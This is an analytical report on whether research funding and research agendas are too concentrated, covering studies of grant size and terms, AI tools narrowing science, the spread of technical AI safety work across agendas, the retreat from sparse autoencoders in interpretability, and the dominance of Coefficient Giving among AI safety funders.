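The evidence that large grants bring diminishing returns is less solid than the title of *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* implies. The study covers 12,720 researchers in Québec and grants awarded from 1998 to 2012. In health and the social sciences, about a fifth of the researchers held 80 per cent of the money. The team related each person's yearly output to their yearly funding with a standard formula from economics:

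output = α × funding^β

If β is below 1, doubling the funding less than doubles the output. For papers in natural sciences and engineering, β was 0.32, so a researcher with twice the money published about 25 per cent more. When the team removed 60 outliers from the 3,142 researchers in that group, β rose to 0.92, so a researcher with twice the money published about 90 per cent more. For highly cited papers, β rose to 1.22, which means increasing returns. In health and the social sciences, returns still diminished after the team removed outliers, though less steeply.

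Those outliers included the 20 best-funded researchers in the group, who received 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published five times as many papers. Many of them were deans or department heads. Their names may help win grants that other people then use, in which case the figures understate what the money achieved. The team can't say whether the grants caused the output.

Even a firm result would concern only who gets the money. The team advises funders to give smaller grants to more people. A funder could do that by dividing one amyloid laboratory's budget among five amyloid laboratories, which would increase the number of grant holders without changing the effective number of research agendas.

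The terms of a grant may matter more than its size. In 2011 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and the economist Gustavo Manso compared life scientists who worked for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists who depended on ordinary federal grants. The institute is an American charity that funds researchers for long periods and tolerates early failure. Schweiger and colleagues describe research of this kind as showing that risky work produces more breakthroughs when funders reward long-term success than when they give short grants with predefined results.

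The main weakness of the comparison is that the institute chooses people it considers exceptionally promising, and its judges may see qualities that don't appear in a publication record. Its investigators also receive generous funding, so it is hard to separate the effect of the institute's patience from the effect of its money. The comparison is also between individual scientists, so it doesn't show whether long grants make a field more diverse. Long grants give scientists the freedom to try a minority approach, but they might all use it to take risks within the dominant one.

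A Japanese study summarised by Schweiger and colleagues suggests that the best type of funding depends on the scientist's seniority and status. It compared competitive grants with block funding, which universities receive without writing project proposals. Competitive grants were associated with papers of greater novelty from senior and high-status researchers, but of lower novelty from junior and lower-status ones. The study doesn't establish that the type of funding caused these differences, but they fit the complaint that young scientists have to write safe proposals. A funder who wants newcomers to take up an unpopular approach may do better to offer them steady salaries than to hold another grant competition.

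### Whether AI tools narrow the range of topics

AI tools could narrow research because they work best where data are plentiful. Hao and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), accepted by *Nature*, looked for this effect in 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Their combined work, however, covered a narrower range and moved towards the areas with the most data.

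The figures for individual success are comparisons, and they don't show what AI would do for a typical scientist, because people in productive, well-equipped laboratories may have adopted the tools first. The narrowing is also in topics rather than approaches, a limitation shared by Klinger and colleagues' work on AI research. Most of the data predate today's AI agents, which can do much more of a research project than earlier tools could.

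If the pattern is real, competition for credit can lead scientists to concentrate on the same topics instead of spreading them out as it did in Kitcher's model. Scientists who move to data-rich topics seem to gain citations by working where many others already do.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) appears to contradict this, because it reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel as well as more cited. Both findings can be true. Suppose 20 laboratories leave 20 different subjects to study protein structure with a new AI method. Each of their papers may combine ideas that nobody has combined before, but the laboratories together now study fewer subjects. The paper also finds that the results depend heavily on how researchers use AI, and that work that adapts AI to a particular field scores high on both citations and novelty of subject.

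Duede and Evans worry that laboratories that adopt AI may come to make the same mistakes, because most scientific AI now relies on deep neural networks, often the Transformer. They want developers to build more varied systems, including some designed to propose hypotheses that human scientists are unlikely to reach soon. In earlier work, Evans and others generated such hypotheses by modelling where scientists were already looking and steering the AI away from those areas. A funder would still have to find laboratories willing to test ideas that no established group has a stake in.

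### A competition policy for science

How much these studies can tell a funder about minority approaches depends on what each one measured.

| Study | What it measured | Bearing on the diversity of approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | Who enters a subfield after a star dies | Partial: newcomers bring outside ideas, but not necessarily rival approaches |
| Chu and Evans | Turnover among the most-cited papers | Indirect |
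| Danchev and colleagues | Replication of claims by centralised and decentralised groups | Direct for teams and methods, but not for rival theories |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Reviewers' scores for novel proposals | Partial: misses old but unpopular approaches |
| *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* | Output per dollar | None: concerns only who gets the money |
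| Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso | Output under long and short grants | Indirect: concerns the terms on which individuals get money |
| Hao and colleagues | Range of topics in work that uses AI | Indirect: topics are not approaches |

Duede and Evans propose that governments protect competition between scientific approaches much as they protect it between companies. A competition regulator may block a merger that would leave a market with too few rivals. The scientific version would give funders guidelines for ensuring that independent teams check important findings and that researchers try several approaches to major problems. A new agency, a unit inside each existing funder, or a loose network of advisers could do this. The first step would be to measure how much scientists depend on the same data, methods and colleagues.

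The first purpose has better evidence, from Danchev and colleagues' study. A funder can also pay for an independent check without deciding which neglected theory deserves support.

The second purpose is harder to achieve, because someone has to decide what counts as a separate approach. This is why the estimates of amyloid's share of NIH work differed so widely. Antitrust regulators have a similar problem when they define a market. A research regulator who looked only at concentration might also have demanded more money for rivals to the cholesterol hypothesis after the statin trials had largely settled the matter.

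Duede and Evans also overstate some of their evidence. They write that after a star scientist dies, innovation emerges only if the star's former students don't control the top journals and grant panels. But Azoulay and colleagues found that even where the star's co-authors had written many editorials, a rough sign of influence over journals, outsiders' papers rose by about 9 per cent, compared with 16 per cent elsewhere. Evans also co-wrote both the study of large fields and the study of drugs and genes. His own proposal implies that those findings need confirmation from people who don't work with him.

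None of these studies tests the remedy of reserving a share of funding for minority approaches. Several find that concentration is associated with worse or narrower results, but they don't show what would happen if a funder moved a tenth of its budget to neglected approaches. The money might rescue a good approach, or it might go to approaches that reviewers had rejected for sound reasons.

Schweiger and colleagues urge funders to run experiments on their own decisions. To test the effect of reserving a share of funding for minority approaches, a funder could list many subfields, reserve money for such approaches in a random half of them, and compare the two halves years later. The experiment would have to be very large if it measured success by breakthroughs. If the reserved money raised a subfield's chance of a breakthrough within ten years from 5 to 10 per cent, the funder would need about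 430 subfields in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

A smaller trial could look at earlier signs, such as whether more people propose unorthodox work and whether those funded are still pursuing it five years later. Schweiger and colleagues report that the best rejected proposals do about as well as the accepted ones on later measures such as citations, so a funder that took the reserved money from its weakest successful applications would probably lose little ordinary output.

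## Alignment research: how concentrated the work is

A funder who wants to reserve money for minority approaches to alignment first needs to know which approaches those are. The fullest attempt to identify them is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series. The team collected more than 3,000 links to papers, blog posts and organisations, nearly all from the year to November 2025, and sorted the ones it kept into research agendas.

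The lists contain 772 outputs in 74 agendas, and the agendas fall into seven broad groups. In black-box work, researchers try to understand or improve a model's behaviour mostly without looking inside it, for example by changing the data it learns from. Evaluations measure what models can do and how they misbehave. Theory is mathematical and philosophical work on what it would mean for a powerful system to be aligned. Multi-agent work deals with many AI systems and people at once.

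| Group | Outputs | Share of outputs | Rough share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box work | 222 | 29% | 44% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% | 21% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% | 2% |
| Multi-agent work | 62 | 8% | 2% |
| Using AI to align AI | 25 | 3% | 2% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% | 3% |

### How the sorting changes the answer

Measured by outputs, the seven groups have an effective number of 4.5, so the field is about as concentrated as one with four or five groups of equal size. When the same outputs are sorted into the 74 agendas, the effective number is 42. The largest agenda, red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to expose its faults, has only 7 per cent of the outputs. By comparison, amyloid was the target of about two-thirds of Alzheimer's trials between 2002 and 2012.

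The figure of 42 exaggerates the variety, though. Arb Research gives separate entries to tests for deception, scheming (deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden goal) and sandbagging (doing badly on a test on purpose), although the people who write these tests share many methods and worries. According to the review's *Methodology* web page, work can count as an agenda because it has similar methods, similar aims or just a common circle of collaborators. If each agenda needed its own method and its own account of how it would solve the problem, many of the 74 would merge.

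Counting outputs also has flaws. The same paper can appear under several agendas, and the red-teaming list includes one Anthropic report twice. A short blog post counts as much as a year-long experiment. A paper that criticizes an approach adds to that approach's total, much as a grant to test a rival to the amyloid hypothesis could add to the count of projects that mention amyloid.

Arb Research used only public sources, so its list misses work that companies keep private. It also admits that it mostly captured work that people can already write papers about, so early ideas without a clear result are undercounted. AE Studio, one of the organisations listed, pointed out that the titles given for all three of its papers did not exist and that a language model had probably invented them. The links led to real papers, so the totals didn't change, but other entries may contain similar mistakes.

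### Counting people and conference papers

For most agendas Arb Research also guesses the number of full-time staff, usually as a wide range such as 10 to 50. The last column of the table uses the middle of each range, which gives an effective number of about 3.2 for the seven groups. This is lower than 4.5 mainly because of one entry, the staff who train companies' models to behave well after their initial training, whom Arb Research puts at more than 500 "in some sense". Without them the effective number is about 3.7, and interpretability becomes the largest group.

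Whether those 500 people do alignment research depends partly on the definition. Much of their work makes a product more helpful and polite, and companies would pay for it even if nobody worried about dangerous AI. But it is also how companies align their models today, so a count limited to people who call themselves safety researchers leaves out the work most likely to shape the next model.

A public list of 70 technical safety organisations, last counted in September 2025, uses a narrower definition than Arb Research. It includes about 620 people, while Arb Research's midpoints add up to roughly 2,500. Arb Research's total is also higher because it counts some people several times, as they work on several agendas. On the list, about a fifth of the staff work on interpretability, a sixth on evaluations and 2 per cent on theory. A third are in a miscellaneous category, so an effective number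 would be meaningless.

These shares are rough too. The list puts each organisation's staff into one category, so all 40 people it counts at Anthropic appear under interpretability, although Arb Research names 13 safety teams there. It also includes one organisation twice and leaves out many academics who work on the same problems outside safety organisations.

In both counts, very few people work on theory, so one organisation's departure can matter a great deal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in the field, closed its technical programme in 2024 and now does advocacy. It had employed ten of the 18 people listed as working on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agents are.

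The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to the middle of 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. Safety's share of papers grew from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Of the safety papers, 28 per cent are on interpretability, 25 per cent on attacks on models and defences against them, 20 per cent on alignment training, and about 1 per cent on agent foundations.

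| What is counted | Number of categories | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Arb Research's outputs, by agenda | 74 | 42 |
| The same outputs, by broad group | 7 | 4.5 |
| Arb Research's staff estimates, by broad group | 7 | 3.2 |
| Conference safety papers, 2019–2026, by topic | 17 | 6.1 |

Conference papers are also a biased sample, because they include only work that reviewers accepted. AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be misaligned, has nine conference papers in the whole period, but Arb Research counted 22 outputs on it in a single year. The leading topic at conferences can change, as it did in 2023, when interpretability overtook adversarial robustness, which protects models from inputs designed to fool them and had been the largest topic from 2020 to 2022.

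None of these counts measures spending, because an experiment that needs thousands of chips and a proof that needs almost no equipment may each produce one paper.

### What could narrow the field

Companies influence which topics researchers choose because they control the most capable models. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best systems. The article also describes how an anonymous former OpenAI employee saw policy, communications and legal staff search research papers for anything unflattering. He said people avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish.

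That is one person's account of one company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that researchers work on what they want and that he can rarely direct them. Arb Research quotes this remark to explain why it is hard to describe the company as having a single plan. Both accounts could be true, because a company can let researchers choose their subjects and still discourage a subject by making the results difficult to publish.

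Training programmes bring newcomers into existing agendas. In MATS, the best-known programme, early-career researchers work with an established mentor, usually on a problem close to the mentor's own. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years. MATS led 48 papers in the conference count, more than any other safety organisation or programme it tracked. This kind of growth favours agendas that already have mentors, much as large laboratories in other sciences train students in the methods of the laboratory head. An approach with two researchers can take perhaps four trainees a year, however good it is. A count of mentors by agenda would show how strong this effect is.

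Supervisors also respond to demand from students and funders. In 2024, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe half-jokingly explained why academics who study language were taking up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

The field's social ties are unusually close. Transformer reports that most safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends, colleagues or partners at the leading AI companies or in neighbouring safety groups. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for his small team, told the magazine that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Krueger collected the reasons researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

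Many researchers have good reasons for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. But people who share offices, readers and friends are more likely to make the same mistakes. "Lessons from a Chimp", a paper cited by the publication Transformer, makes this complaint about research on scheming. It compares the field with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did. It notes that a small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that members of this group already expected dangerous AI.

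The danger they describe is real, but the close-knit group now produces only a small part of the published work. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16 per cent. The search missed some links, and papers from outside the group may have less influence on what AI companies do. Still, it is becoming harder for any one social circle to steer the field.

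### The bet on today's language models

The field looks more concentrated if the work is sorted by what it assumes about future AI. Black-box work, interpretability and evaluations make up 79 per cent of the outputs Arb Research counted, and most of that work studies current language models. If the three count as a single approach, the effective number of approaches falls from 4.5 to 1.6. This grouping slightly overstates the concentration because some of the work in it concerns other kinds of AI, although some work in the smaller groups also depends on language models.

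This work shares the assumption that the most dangerous future systems will resemble today's closely enough for current findings to apply. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first AI that could do nearly all human mental work to be a language model with some improvements, while four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, an interviewee, recalled that many people had earlier expected general AI to look like AlphaGo because that was the recent breakthrough. He wondered whether people were making the same mistake again.

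Two of the seven gave a reason for studying language models that doesn't depend on the forecast. Researchers can run experiments on systems that exist, and nobody knows how to prepare for a design that hasn't been invented. The forecast has also held up well since the interviews, as language models have improved greatly. Concentrating on them is therefore easier to defend now than in 2023.

A few agendas prepare for future AI that works differently from today's. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI researcher, studies how the brain produces social instincts, so that people could build something similar into a future AI that learns more like a brain. Arb Research estimates that between one and five people work on this. Another agenda, called high-actuation spaces, starts from the possibility that later AI will run on a different kind of computation, which would make today's methods of looking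 inside models useless. Between one and ten people work on it.

Many researchers who study language models also rely on the same further assumptions. Arb Research lists what would have to be true for ordinary company training to be enough to align models. For example, deception would have to be difficult for models, and dangerous abilities would have to be harder to produce than good behaviour. If one of these assumptions is false, many researchers will be wrong at once, and another 20 variants of the same training method wouldn't help.

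### The rise and partial retreat of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the best test so far of how the field responds when a popular agenda disappoints. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the researcher Neel Nanda, says it grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. Mechanistic interpretability was also one of the three most popular answers when *Big Picture AI Safety* asked experts which research directions excited them most.

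Interpretability is attractive because a model might behave well in every test and badly afterwards, and a researcher who could read its internal workings might see this coming. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this case in an April 2025 essay. He added that opaque models are unsuitable for decisions that the law requires someone to explain, and that interpretability could help scientists learn from what models discover about proteins and DNA.

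For some time the leading tool was the sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas, so examining them one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will match a recognisable concept, such as a place, an emotion or an intention to deceive.

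In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published discouraging results for sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared them with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector hadn't seen before. Linear probes are a much simpler method, in which researchers collect labelled examples and find the weighted sum of activations that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes worked better and took less compute. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

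Other tests support the same conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tried several further uses, such as spotting poor-quality data, and got similar results from simple methods, though it didn't rule out that the tools might help with other tasks. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two are not independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is more independent. It used artificial data built from features the researchers had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Real models may be easier or harder than artificial data, but this result makes it hard to trust the method when the features aren't known in advance.

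By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had gone further, announcing that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering, which aims to explain a whole model, to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers now start from a practical safety problem, use whatever method works, and measure progress on tasks that stand in for the real goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gave an example from Anthropic. When researchers there studied how a Claude model notices that someone is testing it, pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction worked better than more complex methods.

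### Whether it was a fashion

The best-known critics of mechanistic interpretability are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that the goal itself is mistaken. An advanced model can take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to follow. If someone could, they say, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. Any short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, where accidents tend to happen.

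They also list several earlier methods that excited people and then disappointed them. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its decision. When researchers replaced parts of a trained model with random values, the maps barely changed, so they could hardly have shown what the model had learned. In 2021 another team found a single unit in a language model that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different set of texts.

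Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the agenda's popularity should depend on its record and not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They offer no direct evidence that the field chose its priorities this way. Anthropic's enthusiasm plausibly attracted students and money, but it is unlikely that the company and its allies simply paid for the agenda's growth. Anthropic researchers appear on only 51 of the conference safety papers, and only 120 credit Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field. Even if all of those papers concerned interpretability, about three-quarters of the 657 interpretability papers would have neither connection. The search missed some links, however, and many of the papers are not about mechanistic work. Anthropic could also have set a fashion that others followed without its money.

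Hendrycks also has a stake in the alternative he recommends, representation engineering, which he helped develop and which looks for patterns across many units at once. His judgement that the returns from interpretability are "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh, since linear probes and steering also work on a model's internals and have proved useful. One version of the essay opens with the claim that DeepMind was giving mechanistic interpretability as a whole a lower priority, whereas the version from AI Frontiers (2025) correctly refers only to sparse autoencoders. However, DeepMind's team later moved closer to his position on which methods to use.

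The episode resembles a fashion in some ways. Hundreds of people took up the agenda before anyone had shown that its main tool could beat a simple alternative on a practical task. Arb Research still found 44 outputs from the year to November 2025 on sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders. That made sparse coding the second-largest of the 74 agendas. But several of these outputs were criticisms, and others must have been well under way before the bad results came out.

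The correction was much quicker than in Alzheimer's research, partly because an interpretability experiment can take weeks while an Alzheimer's trial takes years. The people with the most to lose ran the tests and published the results, even though they didn't think the results would make a good paper. Andrey Galichin, for example, co-wrote the paper on the 2026 test a year after leading one that used sparse autoencoders to interpret a model's reasoning. The correction is good evidence against lock-in, at least for research methods. In Alzheimer's research, when several laboratories failed to find the amyloid cluster that Sylvain Lesné had reported, few of them published their failures.

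Some doubt that the correction was an improvement. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if every project has to beat a simple baseline, the projects that survive will be good at beating baselines and may explain nothing. One commenter on the DeepMind team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected that the most important discoveries seldom come with a plan for using them. Newton could not have predicted how people would use mechanics, and would probably have dropped it if he had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years.

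The objection has some force, because neural networks in the 1990s would also have failed a demand for practical results. It justifies keeping some people on the ambitious version, but not hundreds. The way the field changes course also carries a risk. DeepMind's researchers changed their own plans and called on others in companies and universities to join them. If most of them do, one dominant approach to interpretability will replace another, and both will study the same kind of model.

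### When agreement is a good sign

The alignment theorist John Wentworth sees agreement among researchers as encouraging. In an interview he said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come from very different directions and ended up working on basically the same problem. They wanted to know what an abstraction is and where human concepts come from. If people and AI systems use similar concepts, researchers might be able to find those concepts inside a model and use them to specify what people want. Wentworth compared the agreement to convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals develop similar bodies under the same conditions. He thinks people have to work through several layers of the alignment problem before they see the main obstacle, and that those who do tend to see the same one.

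If he is right, telling researchers to spread out would be harmful, because some would have to leave the problem they consider most important for one they think matters less, to make the field look varied.

Others worry that the agreement comes from a shared education. For years people usually came to the field by reading the same few authors, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Newcomers who hadn't read them could find it hard to get a hearing. Ben Garfinkel has argued that some of the classic writings failed to separate the question of whether AI will reach human level suddenly from the question of whether it will then suddenly go far beyond it. Readers who had all learned the argument from the same sources would have had trouble noticing this.

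The field was never as uniform as this suggests. Many of its leading figures, including Christiano, Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accepted only parts of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote. *Big Picture AI Safety* found more disagreement with standard views than its interviewer had expected. But the interviewer had picked people partly for their range of opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available. Several interviewees thought the field was too insular or lacked independent thought.

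The strength of agreement as evidence depends mostly on whether people reached it independently. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular problem is the central one. A researcher working alone would choose it 60 per cent of the time if it is central, and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. If three researchers choose it independently, the outsider should raise the probability to about 87 per cent. If one chooses it and persuades the other two, the outsider should count only one choice and raise the probability to about 43 per cent.

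Wentworth's example is probably somewhere between the two. The three men may have started from different ideas, but they belonged to a small field in which people read and argued with one another. Abram Demski, another theorist, describes a similar case in a passage that Arb Research reprints. He had watched his colleagues' research diverge for a decade. Then, in the spring of 2025, a conversation with Garrabrant and further talks with his usual colleagues left him feeling that their views had converged. Such agreement is a good reason for them to work together, but it is weak evidence that they are right, since they had been talking all along. Wentworth's example is also selected, because he named researchers who agreed with him and not those who started from other ideas and reached different conclusions.

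Agreement in a field is less likely to be a shared mistake if people from other fields reach the same view before they read the standard arguments. A research group could test this by describing the problem plainly to mathematicians, biologists and economists and asking them separately what they would work on. Agreement is also more likely to be well founded if findings hold up when teams with other methods and no common authors repeat them, as claims about drugs and genes did more often in decentralised communities. Researchers who move to an agenda after it produces results and leave when it fails are responding to evidence. They took up sparse autoencoders before the practical tests, and how quickly they leave will show how much the results mattered to them.

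About 800 of the 954 conference papers on safety from 2026 have no known link to the safety organisations, training programmes or funders. If these papers cover much the same topics as the other 150, social ties probably don't explain the field's priorities, although both groups of researchers may prefer topics that are easy to publish. If the topics differ a great deal, the close-knit group has its own preferences, and someone should ask where they came from. The data on each paper are public, so anyone could compare the topics now.

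## Alignment funding: one dominant donor or several

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, provides more than half of the charitable money for AI safety. Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, started it, and their foundation, Good Ventures, still provides most of its money. If Coefficient Giving turns down an alignment researcher who works outside the AI companies, that researcher has few other places to apply.

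### Who gives what

Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people who seek or make grants, estimates how much eleven funders give. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn.

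| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Six smaller funders | About 30 | 5% | About 60 | 4% |
| **Effective number of funders** | **1.8** | | **2.7** | |

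Charitable funding in 2025 was therefore about as concentrated as if two equal funders had provided all of it. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million instead of the bulletin's $400 million gives an effective number of 2.0 funders.

The rise to 2.7 is less certain because it depends mostly on the OpenAI Foundation, without which the effective number for 2026 is only 2.1. The bulletin's $250 million figure for the foundation is a guess based on $130 million of grants announced so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. The foundation's AI programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The Longview figure is double its total for the first six months, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

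These totals also include much that isn't alignment research, such as policy work and training courses. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, put its 2025 technical AI safety grants at just over $140 million, or about two-fifths of the $351 million. Funding for alignment research alone could be more or less concentrated than the totals in the table.

### Company and government money

AI companies may spend more on alignment than all these funders together, but that spending is hard to separate from product development costs. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has both commercial value and a public benefit. Arb Research's estimate includes about 500 model trainers. If each costs $1 million a year in pay and computing power, which is only a guess, the total is $500 million,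 more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

AI companies spend their alignment money mostly on their own staff, which does little to help an outsider with an unusual idea. Alignment also has no equivalent of the NIH. The publication Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute does such research, but most non-profits in the field depend on donors.

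Some of these non-profits have several donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's backers. But Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote in January 2025 that many organisations in the field got about 80 per cent of their budget from a single donor, Good Ventures.

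### The argument for a second large funder

In July 2026 a British adviser to wealthy donors argued that two funders of Coefficient Giving's size would be better than one twice as big. He also manages a small global health fund, so he stands to gain if donors look beyond the largest organisations. He tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

He judges how concentrated funding is by asking whether another funder could take over as a grantee's main supporter if the current one left. He thinks no other funder could do this for many of the organisations that Coefficient Giving supports. In those cases, one programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether an organisation survives. He has also sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. An organisation that asks this may drop an idea before any funder sees it. Some Alzheimer's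 researchers similarly adapted to their funders by adding amyloid work to their proposals to please reviewers.

His other main worries are that everyone inherits a dominant funder's blind spots, and that a scandal or a fall in its assets would hurt the whole field at once. The FTX Foundation, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in 2022. It had provided a fairly small part of the field's funding, but some people had already left jobs to start projects it was expected to support.

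A dominant funder can also change its mind. Todd reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds could have feelings, and groups linked to the rationalist community, including MIRI. Each decision may have been sensible, but a group that lost this support had little chance of replacing it because the effective number of funders was about two.

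The effect of new money on concentration depends heavily on who distributes it. Suppose donors add $1 billion a year to the funding expected in 2026. Giving it all through Coefficient Giving would lower the effective number of funders from 2.7 to about 1.9, while giving it all through a new, separate funder would raise the number to about 3.6.

The adviser also doubts that a large funder can more than double its grants each year, so a large influx of donations might go unspent. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are evidence against this, since they doubled in 2025 and will nearly triple in 2026. Its giving across all causes grew more slowly, by just over 50 per cent in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

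He concedes that new funders would have drawbacks. They would compete for the few experienced grantmakers, and their early decisions would probably be worse. Two funders might unknowingly pay for the same project. A single large funder can also make bets that smaller ones can't. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is slightly more than all the other funders in the table combined gave in 2025. For an approach that needs a critical mass of people or computing power, one grant of this size may achieve more than a dozen small ones.

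### Coefficient Giving's own case for more funders

Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, agrees that the field needs others. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) points out that funding is concentrated in Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, and that other funders could correct their blind spots. For example, Coefficient Giving says it was slow to recognise that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of that work.

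Coefficient Giving also says that it sometimes finds excellent projects that Good Ventures chooses not to support. Some belong to conservative policy groups, which may have more influence if conservative donors fund them. Many of its best grantees don't want to get half or more of their budget from any single source. For such a group, each dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to give roughly one more.

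For these reasons, it estimates that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. The organisation was judging its own recommendations, and it made the estimate before its giving nearly tripled in 2026. The estimate is plausible for projects that Good Ventures won't fund, because the best of them are still unfunded.

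Its remaining argument is that AI safety gets too little money overall. It estimates that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024. The comparison shows that AI safety gets relatively little philanthropic money, but not how much good more money would do. The argument would also apply equally well if Coefficient Giving supplied all the extra money itself.

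Coefficient Giving also offers to advise other donors, and its partnerships team was already advising more than 20 of them in 2025. Donors who follow its advice can fund groups that Good Ventures avoids, and they protect grantees if Good Ventures runs short of money. But Coefficient Giving chooses which projects these donors hear about, so its blind spots remain. It seems aware of this, since it also recommends Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which give advice independently.

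### What independence is worth

Suppose a sound but unusual project has a 30 per cent chance of persuading any one funder. If three funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If the three always agree, the chance stays at 30 per cent. Real funders are somewhere in between. If three funders share a single judgement on half of all projects and judge the other half independently, the chance is about 48 per cent.

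Having several independent funders also makes harmful projects more likely to be funded. If each of three funders has a 5 per cent chance of supporting a harmful project by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, and that person is the most likely to have overlooked a danger. In AI safety, for example, a funder might pay for a test of dangerous abilities from which other people also learn how to produce them.

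Given 100 sound projects and 100 harmful ones, three independent funders would support about 36 more sound projects and nine more harmful ones than a single funder would. They would do more good than the single funder unless a harmful project did more than about four times as much damage as a sound one did good. If sound proposals greatly outnumber harmful ones, having independent funders is worthwhile even when each harmful project does more damage than that. But some harms in this field could be enormous, and nobody has measured how often funders reject sound projects or support harmful ones.

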